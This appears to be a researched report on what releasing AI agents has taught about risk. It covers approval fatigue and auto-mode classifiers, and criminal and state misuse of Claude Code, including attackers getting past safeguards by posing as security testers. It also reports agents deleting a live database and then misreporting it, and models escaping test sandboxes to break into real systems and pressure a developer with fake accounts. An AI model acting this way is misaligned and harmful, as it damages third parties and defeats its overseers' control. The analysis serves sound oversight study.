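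A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfectly careful user would approve 99.5% of commands if only one in 200 were dangerous. The rejection rate for plans is more informative: users rejected 39% of those Claude presented. People have more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command, but the difference still suggests that they read a question more carefully when it comes up rarely and concerns something they care about.

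Many users had also set their agents to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of those rules covered any program written in Python or another common language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

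Anthropic then tested people's attention directly. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At some point in each session, the study replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

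Auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most of these decisions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Humans had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed.

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no files of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew somebody was evaluating them. These conditions do not easily explain the steady decline in attention, since the stakes for each tester stayed the same throughout the session.

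Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so part of the gap could come from a difference in how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

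Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and auto mode's classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had detected the danger but incorrectly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic conceded that auto mode could be less safe for someone who carefully checks every action.

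These results also cast doubt on OpenAI's earlier estimate of how much risk Operator's confirmation requests remove, which is realistic only if users read the requests. A request to approve a purchase is rarer and easier to understand than a request to run a command, so people probably do better than the testers did. How much better depends on how many requests they have already seen that day.

Approval fatigue is the best example so far of a safety lesson from real use. It led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview of auto mode on 24 March, and the company made it the default for many subscribers from 14 August. The lesson should also hold for stronger models, because it is about people's attention, and a more capable agent that takes more steps will produce more requests.

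It is much less clear that Anthropic had to release Claude Code to learn this. The 52 mistakes and the 10,000 ordinary actions that Anthropic used to measure false alarms all came from employees' sessions. The company could have run the experiment with paid testers before launch.

OpenAI found the same problem largely by watching its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a sizeable minority of internal Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts Codex with its restrictions off.

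OpenAI took a similar approach to Anthropic's. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to answer three questions instead of 720.

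Customer use also showed how widespread the habit was among people who don't build AI for a living, which probably made it easier to justify changing the default. But Anthropic had not released Claude Code to learn about risk, and the product had been on the market for thirteen months before auto mode appeared. The clearest lesson from real use therefore came from an ordinary product, and a company could have learned most of it earlier by studying its own employees closely.

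### How little OpenAI has published about its customers

OpenAI released Operator partly to watch real use, but it has published very little about what it saw. It has released no study of Operator or ChatGPT agent, comparable to Anthropic's work on computer use, that describes the misuse it found or how people supervised the agents.

Even the number of people using ChatGPT agent came from a leak. In *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, The Information cited an unnamed person who said that the product peaked at four million weekly paying users around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. According to this person, people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent. This is a lesson from release, but it is about demand rather than risk. The decline also left OpenAI with fewer users from whom to learn about risk than use at launch had suggested.

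OpenAI has said more about Codex, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). In a small sample of individual users, the share who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI model estimated these times from the users' requests.

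People also began to run several agents at once. In one week of June 2026, about a third of outside users had at least two Codex agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff, nearly 29% had five or more. These figures matter for safety because someone managing five agents can't follow each one closely. But Johnston and colleagues were studying productivity. They measured the size and length of the work, and didn't report how often users approved actions, interrupted the agent or suffered harm.

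OpenAI's most relevant safety data again come from its employees. IT Brief UK reported that the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers dangers such as a model scheming against its developer.

This is a very large amount of evidence to gather without any customers. It is of little use for learning about criminals or careless beginners, but it can show whether an agent oversteps its instructions during real work. Codex had roughly eight million weekly users by mid-July 2026, according to OpenAI executives' counts reported by The Next Web (2026), so OpenAI could presumably publish similar figures for public use.

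### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only the traffic that passes through its own systems, and often understands only part of it. When another company has built the agent, Anthropic can't reliably link the agent's separate actions into a single session. It also may not be able to tell whether a customer has someone check the agent's work later or has nobody check it at all.

The companies also choose what to publish. The data on approval fatigue appeared in an article promoting auto mode, and in every comparison it reported, auto mode did as well as or better than the alternative. Sumers and colleagues described the worst misuse they had seen but did not say how many accounts Anthropic had reviewed, warned or banned. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how many accounts the "limited" spam involved, or whether misuse grew as the agents improved.

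The hardest thing to learn from monitoring is how much harm it missed. Suppose 1,000 customers misuse an agent and the monitoring system flags 50 accounts, of which reviewers confirm 45. The system was right about 90% of the accounts it flagged, but it missed 955 of the 1,000 customers. The company could look for the others by checking a random sample of unflagged accounts, but if only one in 10,000 of those accounts is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain no harmful accounts about 90% of the time.

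Reports from people provide a partial check on monitoring. OpenAI compared its internal monitor's flags with incidents that employees had reported separately, and IT Brief UK wrote that the monitor had flagged all of them and found others. A developer could do the same with complaints from customers and victims, though this would still miss anything that the monitor hadn't flagged and no person had noticed. Public logs can't reveal the missed crimes, because people who use an agent to commit fraud don't volunteer their sessions to researchers.

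## Criminal and state misuse of released agents

Most of what outsiders know about agents and crime comes from the companies that sell the agents, mainly Anthropic. On 27 February 2025, Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic named advertising spam as the worst misuse of the company's computer-use tool outside testing. Anthropic had released Claude Code three days earlier, and by June it had found a criminal using that agent to break into networks.

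Those findings concern two different products, so they don't show a single agent growing steadily more dangerous. Claude Code also suited hackers better because, like them, it worked with files and typed commands. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a gradual change. In March 2025, hackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot to build malicious software and phishing messages. Once Claude Code came out, they used it to write their scripts faster. By September, one group was using it to carry out much of an attack.

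### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish what the agent had copied, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware does.

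Claude Code worked from a file of standing instructions that falsely described the operation as authorised security testing. It looked for vulnerable networks, helped break into them, and copied and sorted the data, which included patient records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

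Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), it also introduced a new detection method and gave the authorities technical indicators, which are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has reached them. Anthropic didn't explain how it noticed the operation, but it seems to have noticed late, since there were 17 victims.

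Not all AI-assisted crime depended on the new agents. In another case from the same report, a criminal with basic coding skills used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The first advertisement dates from January 2025, a month before Claude Code came out.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger campaign, in which a group used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence.

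The attackers had built a program that broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to many copies of Claude. A person chose the target. Claude then explored the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and stopped for approval before attacking. In one example, Claude worked on this for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and sorting it by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

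Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement with the same title, it said that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people without the agent.

Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it told them. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they aren't a reliable safeguard, because developers are trying to eliminate them for honest customers.

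Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in its models, told Congress that December how the company detected the campaign. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, when one of its automated systems triggered a human investigation. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days, so some may have been active for more than three weeks.

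When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham said the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, split the work into pieces that looked harmless, and told Claude it was doing ethical security testing. Anthropic already knew that harmful work could be split up this way, and had designed its monitoring system for computer use to deal with it. But that system usually summarised one user's activity at a time, and these attackers spread their work over many accounts. That may have helped them avoid detection, though Anthropic hasn't said so.

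Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for hacking and starting work on detecting autonomous attacks early. It also began researching better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts and shared indicators with other AI developers.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

Security researchers criticised the November report immediately, mostly for what it left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators and that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in. A security specialist who writes as djnn said the paper "smells like bullshit" because outsiders could verify so little of it, according to The Stack's *Backlash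 over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. This helped those firms, but it didn't help smaller organisations check their own networks or let the public verify Anthropic's account. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* later added the case to a widely used catalogue of attacks, but the entry is based on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

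The figure of 80 to 90% appears to cover only the work done once the framework was running. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the case looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy. She argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that attackers could get similar efficiency from existing scripts.

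In its announcement of the attack, Anthropic mistakenly wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original rate was hundreds of times too high, though even the corrected rate is faster than a human hacker could manage.

Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published such models, so it had an interest too. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* pointed to a commercial benefit, because customers may see a company that volunteers bad news as transparent, though vague or repeated disclosures can make them sceptical. At the congressional hearing, Graham used the case to argue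 for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic already supported.

These interests are a reason to distrust the report's emphasis more than its basic facts. Anthropic was admitting that a hostile government had used its product to break into other organisations, and it included mistakes that made its model look less impressive. The attribution to China is harder to assess. Anthropic cited overlaps with known Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and operators who kept Chinese office hours and took a Chinese holiday off. Office hours are weak evidence, and Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't reveal.

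Several academics thought the disputed percentages were not the main issue. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, found the attacks trivial but worried about how much of the coordination the AI had done. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University expected such tools to make espionage easier even if Anthropic had overstated the AI's autonomy.

### The Mexican government breach

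The next major case was disclosed by an outside company, so it provides a check on Anthropic's reports. In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security published research on a hacker who had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacks began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' passwords, and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records can't each represent a different living person.

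Accounts of the breach differ on how many organisations it affected. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* described a small group that attacked nine agencies over two and a half months. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reported ten agencies and a financial institution. Claude resisted at first, but the attackers got past its safeguards by posing as bug bounty testers, whom organisations pay to find security flaws. They sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse what they stole.

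Gambit sells cybersecurity, so it also gains from an alarming story, but it doesn't share Anthropic's interest in making Claude look closely supervised. Its findings resemble Anthropic's in an important way, because in all three operations the attackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security work.

### The 2026 operations

Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. It includes fraud, surveillance, distillation and other kinds of misuse, but its longest case studies of agents are about hacking. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show how bad misuse could get but not how common it was.

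| Operator | Targets | What the agents did | What the attackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran much of the phishing, sorted stolen data, and rebuilt malicious software when security products recognised it | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
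| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Explored victims' systems and copied data, often from very general instructions | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations in several countries | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, and collected military and government publications on a schedule | Students' personal data; citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian agency |
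| Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel-booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | Tested many targets in parallel, partly without supervision | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; an AI company's access keys |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 European parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers | Explored networks, reviewed code and helped build a site for looking up political opponents | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including donor lists and minors' student records |

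The agents worked very quickly in some of these cases. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. The activist, working alone, got inside at least 14 organisations and stole about 140,000 records from one of them, including records of people's political opinions.

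In every operation, the attackers relied on methods that hackers used before AI, such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched machines, but agents did work that had previously required a team. The more autonomous operations were not always the more harmful ones, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

Security companies normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their software, which the attackers must then rewrite by hand. The Russian group had agents check whether security products were detecting its software and revise it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, produce new versions faster than defenders could respond.

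Anthropic answered some of the previous year's criticism by publishing indicators for several of these groups. Microsoft had also provided some outside evidence in a July 2026 report on the method the Russian group used against hotel guests. Anthropic is still the only source for how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic also described nine influence operations in the same report, and these did less visible harm. Most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, which few people seem to have read. The operations that reached many people used state radio and television. Anthropic learned of one of them, in the Central African Republic, from outside investigators.

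### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI also publishes threat reports, but the one from October 2025 has less to do with agents. The Stack quoted its description of attackers who used OpenAI's models to create basic programs, of low to middling quality, for controlling infected computers. A chatbot can give this kind of programming help, which is very different from an agent breaking into a network.

The number of published cases is a poor way to compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, because a company that publishes detailed investigations will look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Anthropic may have had more misuse, looked harder for it, or disclosed more of what it found, so the contrast doesn't prove that criminals avoided OpenAI's agents.

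### What Anthropic learned

Anthropic could learn about its models' hacking skills without relying on customers. Graham's team at the company had tracked those skills since late 2022, and by 2025 the models were beating people in some competitions. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had also used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

Real attackers taught Anthropic how people would get around its monitoring. In 2026 it described a market in stolen access, which would have been harder to foresee than an attacker pretending to be a security tester. Criminals collected customers' API keys (codes that let a program use a company's AI model) and used them for attacks, so the activity appeared to come from the customer, who could also be left with the bill. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign this way, and one ShinyHunters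 affiliate used a single victim's key for about three weeks.

Release showed that banning accounts, a safeguard developers had counted on, does little to stop an attacker who can switch to another stolen key. For the same reason, limiting a preview to trusted customers works only as long as those customers protect their access.

Anthropic built a monitoring system for computer use, and within weeks of describing it, the company was also using it to investigate other misuse, including a business that ran political influence networks for several clients, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). This is good evidence for the early-release argument.

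The changes to Claude's safeguards had more mixed results. Anthropic announced a new classifier after the extortion case in August 2025. The espionage campaign's first confirmed attack came the following month, and Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks. The new classifier may have helped, but Anthropic didn't say which system detected it. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers again that autumn, but in December the attackers in Mexico got past Claude's safeguards with much the same cover story.

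This weakness is hard to remove because honest security staff also routinely ask models to find vulnerabilities. Magaziner suggested that such requests should raise an instant flag, but this would flag legitimate work too, and a model that refused all of them would be useless for defence. Developers can instead ask for proof of identity or monitor what the user does next, though both work less well when attackers steal real customers' accounts.

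In 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. If the early misuse cases shaped those safeguards, this finding would be the best sign that the lessons from those cases carried over to stronger models. However, Anthropic did not trace the safeguards to particular cases, and it can report only the misuse it detects.

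### What it cost

These lessons came from harm to people who had not agreed to take part, unlike the volunteers whom Anthropic recruited to test Claude for Chrome and warned about the risks. Many of the patients, taxpayers and party donors whose records the attackers took had probably never used Claude.

Nobody has published a total for the harm. Anthropic gave the sizes of many thefts but rarely their cost or the number of people affected. Most of the losses it described are hard to reverse, because victims can't change a medical history the way they can change a password. The stolen data may also cause harm for years, since criminals resell it and combine it with other leaks. The activist's site did this with tens of millions of rows of data, much of it from earlier breaches.

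Claude also can't be blamed for the whole of every theft. ShinyHunters was known for large thefts and extortion, and criminals were searching the internet for exposed passwords before they had agents. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the extra harm that attackers can do with AI. It described this uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but didn't estimate how many victims would have escaped if the attackers hadn't used AI.

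When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it expected the tool to be misused for spam, misinformation and fraud. Within a year, people were using a different agent, Claude Code, to help extort healthcare providers and spy on governments, which went well beyond the harm Anthropic had predicted. Anthropic had argued that releasing computer use early would make it safer, but it released Claude Code as a product without making that argument. The misuse of Claude Code therefore doesn't show that the argument was wrong for computer use at the time, though it does show how soon the argument stopped being a good guide to Anthropic's agents in general.

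### Whether attackers would have used another agent

Some of the attackers had alternatives to Claude. The activist compared findings from several AI models. Anyone can download PentAGI, a program for running teams of hacking agents, and some of the groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used it or similar software. In October 2025, the security company Volexity reported another suspected China-linked group using language models. Google's Royal Hansen told Congress about malicious software that queried AI models while running.

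But the attackers went to a lot of trouble to use Claude in particular. They stole customers' keys and bought access from dubious resellers. The extortionist who began targeting AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. In Mexico, the attackers had both Claude and GPT-4.1, and they used Claude for the break-ins and GPT-4.1 for the data analysis. Graham thought the Chinese group had probably chosen Claude for its coding and agent skills, and told Congress that many other models could "soon" do the same work.

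If Graham is right, withholding Claude Code would have delayed some attacks and made others less effective. Nobody has measured the delay, but it might have been short because rivals were improving quickly. Withholding Claude Code might have made little difference to ordinary thefts with stolen passwords.

A few observers doubted that a Chinese state group would use an American model. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why the group needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, because they could have used a private model with less chance of detection. Graham's simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the models they had in China.

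Detection is the strongest part of Anthropic's defence. Because the attackers used Claude on Anthropic's servers, the company could see what they were doing, ban them, and warn their targets. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have been watching. Investigators can sometimes recognise AI use from the victim's side. Volexity inferred it from a group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it.

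This advantage is limited. Anthropic caught the extortionist after at least 17 organisations had become targets, and the Chinese group after it had broken into several. Monitoring didn't deter either of them. The comparison with a downloaded model is a reason to keep powerful agents on company servers, where the company can monitor them, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic should have released Claude Code in February 2025 or tested it privately for longer.

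Anthropic defended releasing such models by arguing that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders, and noted that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse data from the espionage campaign. This is true, but a company can give an agent to security teams before releasing it publicly, and Anthropic's investigators didn't need a public release to use Claude. Defenders also have to use the help they get. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack, complained that most organisations can't even patch the servers they know about.

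Graham's testimony also supports an argument against release that he didn't make. He told Congress that Anthropic could catch the Chinese group because the group "had to use our systems", since export controls had kept China from training models as good. If he was right, American developers could have denied the group an agent of that quality for a while by all delaying release. Anthropic couldn't have done this alone if a rival was about to release an equally capable agent.

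## Accidents and unauthorised actions by the agents themselves

Agents also do damage that nobody asked for. Customers have reported losing money, files or time, and in one case a live database, in accidents with released agents. In 2026, models did more serious harm by breaking into real organisations' computers, but this happened during safety tests, not while customers were using them.

### Mistakes in released products

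In OpenAI's tests before release, Operator without safeguards made 13 errors in 100 tasks, five of them hard to undo or possibly serious. With so small a sample, the true rate of these worse errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If asking users to confirm actions removed about 90% of the risk, as OpenAI estimated, there would still be about one such error in every 200 tasks at the measured rate.

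The estimate also depends on very attentive users. Operator asked for confirmation in only 92% of the cases where it should have, so a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asked them about (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). The paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and with users like them the reduction would be about 13%. People checking a shopping basket surely catch a larger share of mistakes than those testers did, but 98% is a lot to expect.

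Operator avoided some of the most serious mistakes by refusing certain tasks. For example, OpenAI didn't let it trade stocks or carry out banking transactions. Operator also refused 94% of high-risk requests in a test on artificial examples.

About two weeks after the launch, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Fowler reported in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) that the agent bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking first. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed. The company's tests had already found that the agent skipped some confirmations.

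Two coding agents did more damage in July 2025, as Ars Technica reported in *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data* (2025). One was Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language instructions. It deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

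The other agent was Google's Gemini CLI, which runs in the terminal. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent didn't detect the failure. It moved the files anyway, and each one overwrote the last.

Of these three cases, only the egg purchase involved an agent whose developer had defended its release partly as a way to learn about risk. Replit and Google released their agents simply as products and had not made that argument, so their accidents don't count against it.

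Developers also probably didn't need a release to learn these lessons. Software engineers kept test data away from live data long before they had agents, and a tester could easily check whether an agent notices a failed command. The cases are also a poor guide to how often accidents happen, because people publish the dramatic ones and no company has published the accident rate among its customers.

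### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were taking a hacking test, and Willison (2026) wrote that they broke into Hugging Face to try to get the answers. TechSpot reported that they also compromised accounts on four other online services.

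The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. In each one, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

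Anthropic found a fourth case in August. The table gives all four.

| Model | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, then took over an unrelated party's machine and read one person's private information | Reached its usage limit |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account | Lost access |
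| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Attacked unrelated systems near its target after the target shut down, and got into one | Recognised a real company |

The methods were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. The models' persistence was more unusual, with each run lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its software, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number so it could register. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

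Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. The first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

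The fourth incident also weakens a piece of evidence in favour of release. When METR (2026) reviewed the risks of Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. However, an early version of that model had broken into a stranger's machine in January, and nobody knew. The weeks of public use were evidence of how the model behaved with ordinary customers, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with an impossible task and an open internet connection.

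Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also had an incident in July. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately connected the models to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker would have. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer in charge into accepting the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the developer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

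Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* noted that China's Moonshot AI has also disclosed unwanted behaviour by its agents.

None of this harm came from releasing agents. It happened during tests, mostly run without the safeguards that customers get, and a company that never sold an agent could have had the same accidents. However, some customers also normally use a model without hacking classifiers. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 this way, by invitation, to organisations doing defensive security work, while Fable 5, the version on general sale, has the classifiers.

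The incidents complicate the comparison between early release and longer private testing. Private testing was probably the careful choice for the weak agents of 2024, but private tests of the 2026 models harmed outsiders who did not know the tests were happening.

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends. The company said the models had been wrong about where they were, arguably with good reason. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company.

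On 9 September, Anthropic largely withdrew this account. It said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now saw two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and recklessness, in which it pressed on with a task although this could do harm.

Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to the change. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Early in the run, it wrote that uploading its software to the real registry would be an attack and "not okay". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, and later assumed that the security scanners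 installing its software were part of the exercise.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, they added signs that the system was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It reliably stopped targeting the real registry only when a message explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry to attack in 22% of replays.

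A reminder to stay within the exercise worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after the model had taken three more turns. This matters for released agents because they may work for hours after their user's last instruction.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target because it was reachable from the exercise. It interacted with the company's site in 69% of replays. A notice on the site that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a direct order from the operator reduced it to zero.

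Anthropic's replays also weakened the reassuring account of the newest model. When Anthropic replayed the point where the internal model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten further actions gave it another 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance. If a model that doesn't stop at first tends never to stop, it might have continued until someone intervened. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth. When the researchers gave the same model an approved way to quit soon after its target disappeared, it did abandon the task every time.

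Replays start after another agent has already misbehaved, so a model may continue bad behaviour that it wouldn't have started. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of unstated doubt about the simulation story, but considered the results only weakly suggestive.

The July explanation was still partly right, because a properly sealed test would have prevented all four break-ins. But the September explanation is more useful for judging released agents, because customers routinely connect agents to real systems and often give them unclear limits or impossible tasks.

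### How often newer models behave this way

Anthropic tested whether the behaviour was a fluke by recreating parts of the incidents in simulated exercises. An automated tester simulated the surrounding world and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In one set, a hacking exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Because the tester was trying to provoke such actions, the figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would repeat the original incident, let alone how often it would misbehave for a customer.

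Another set covered ordinary software work, in tasks that an agent couldn't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
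| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

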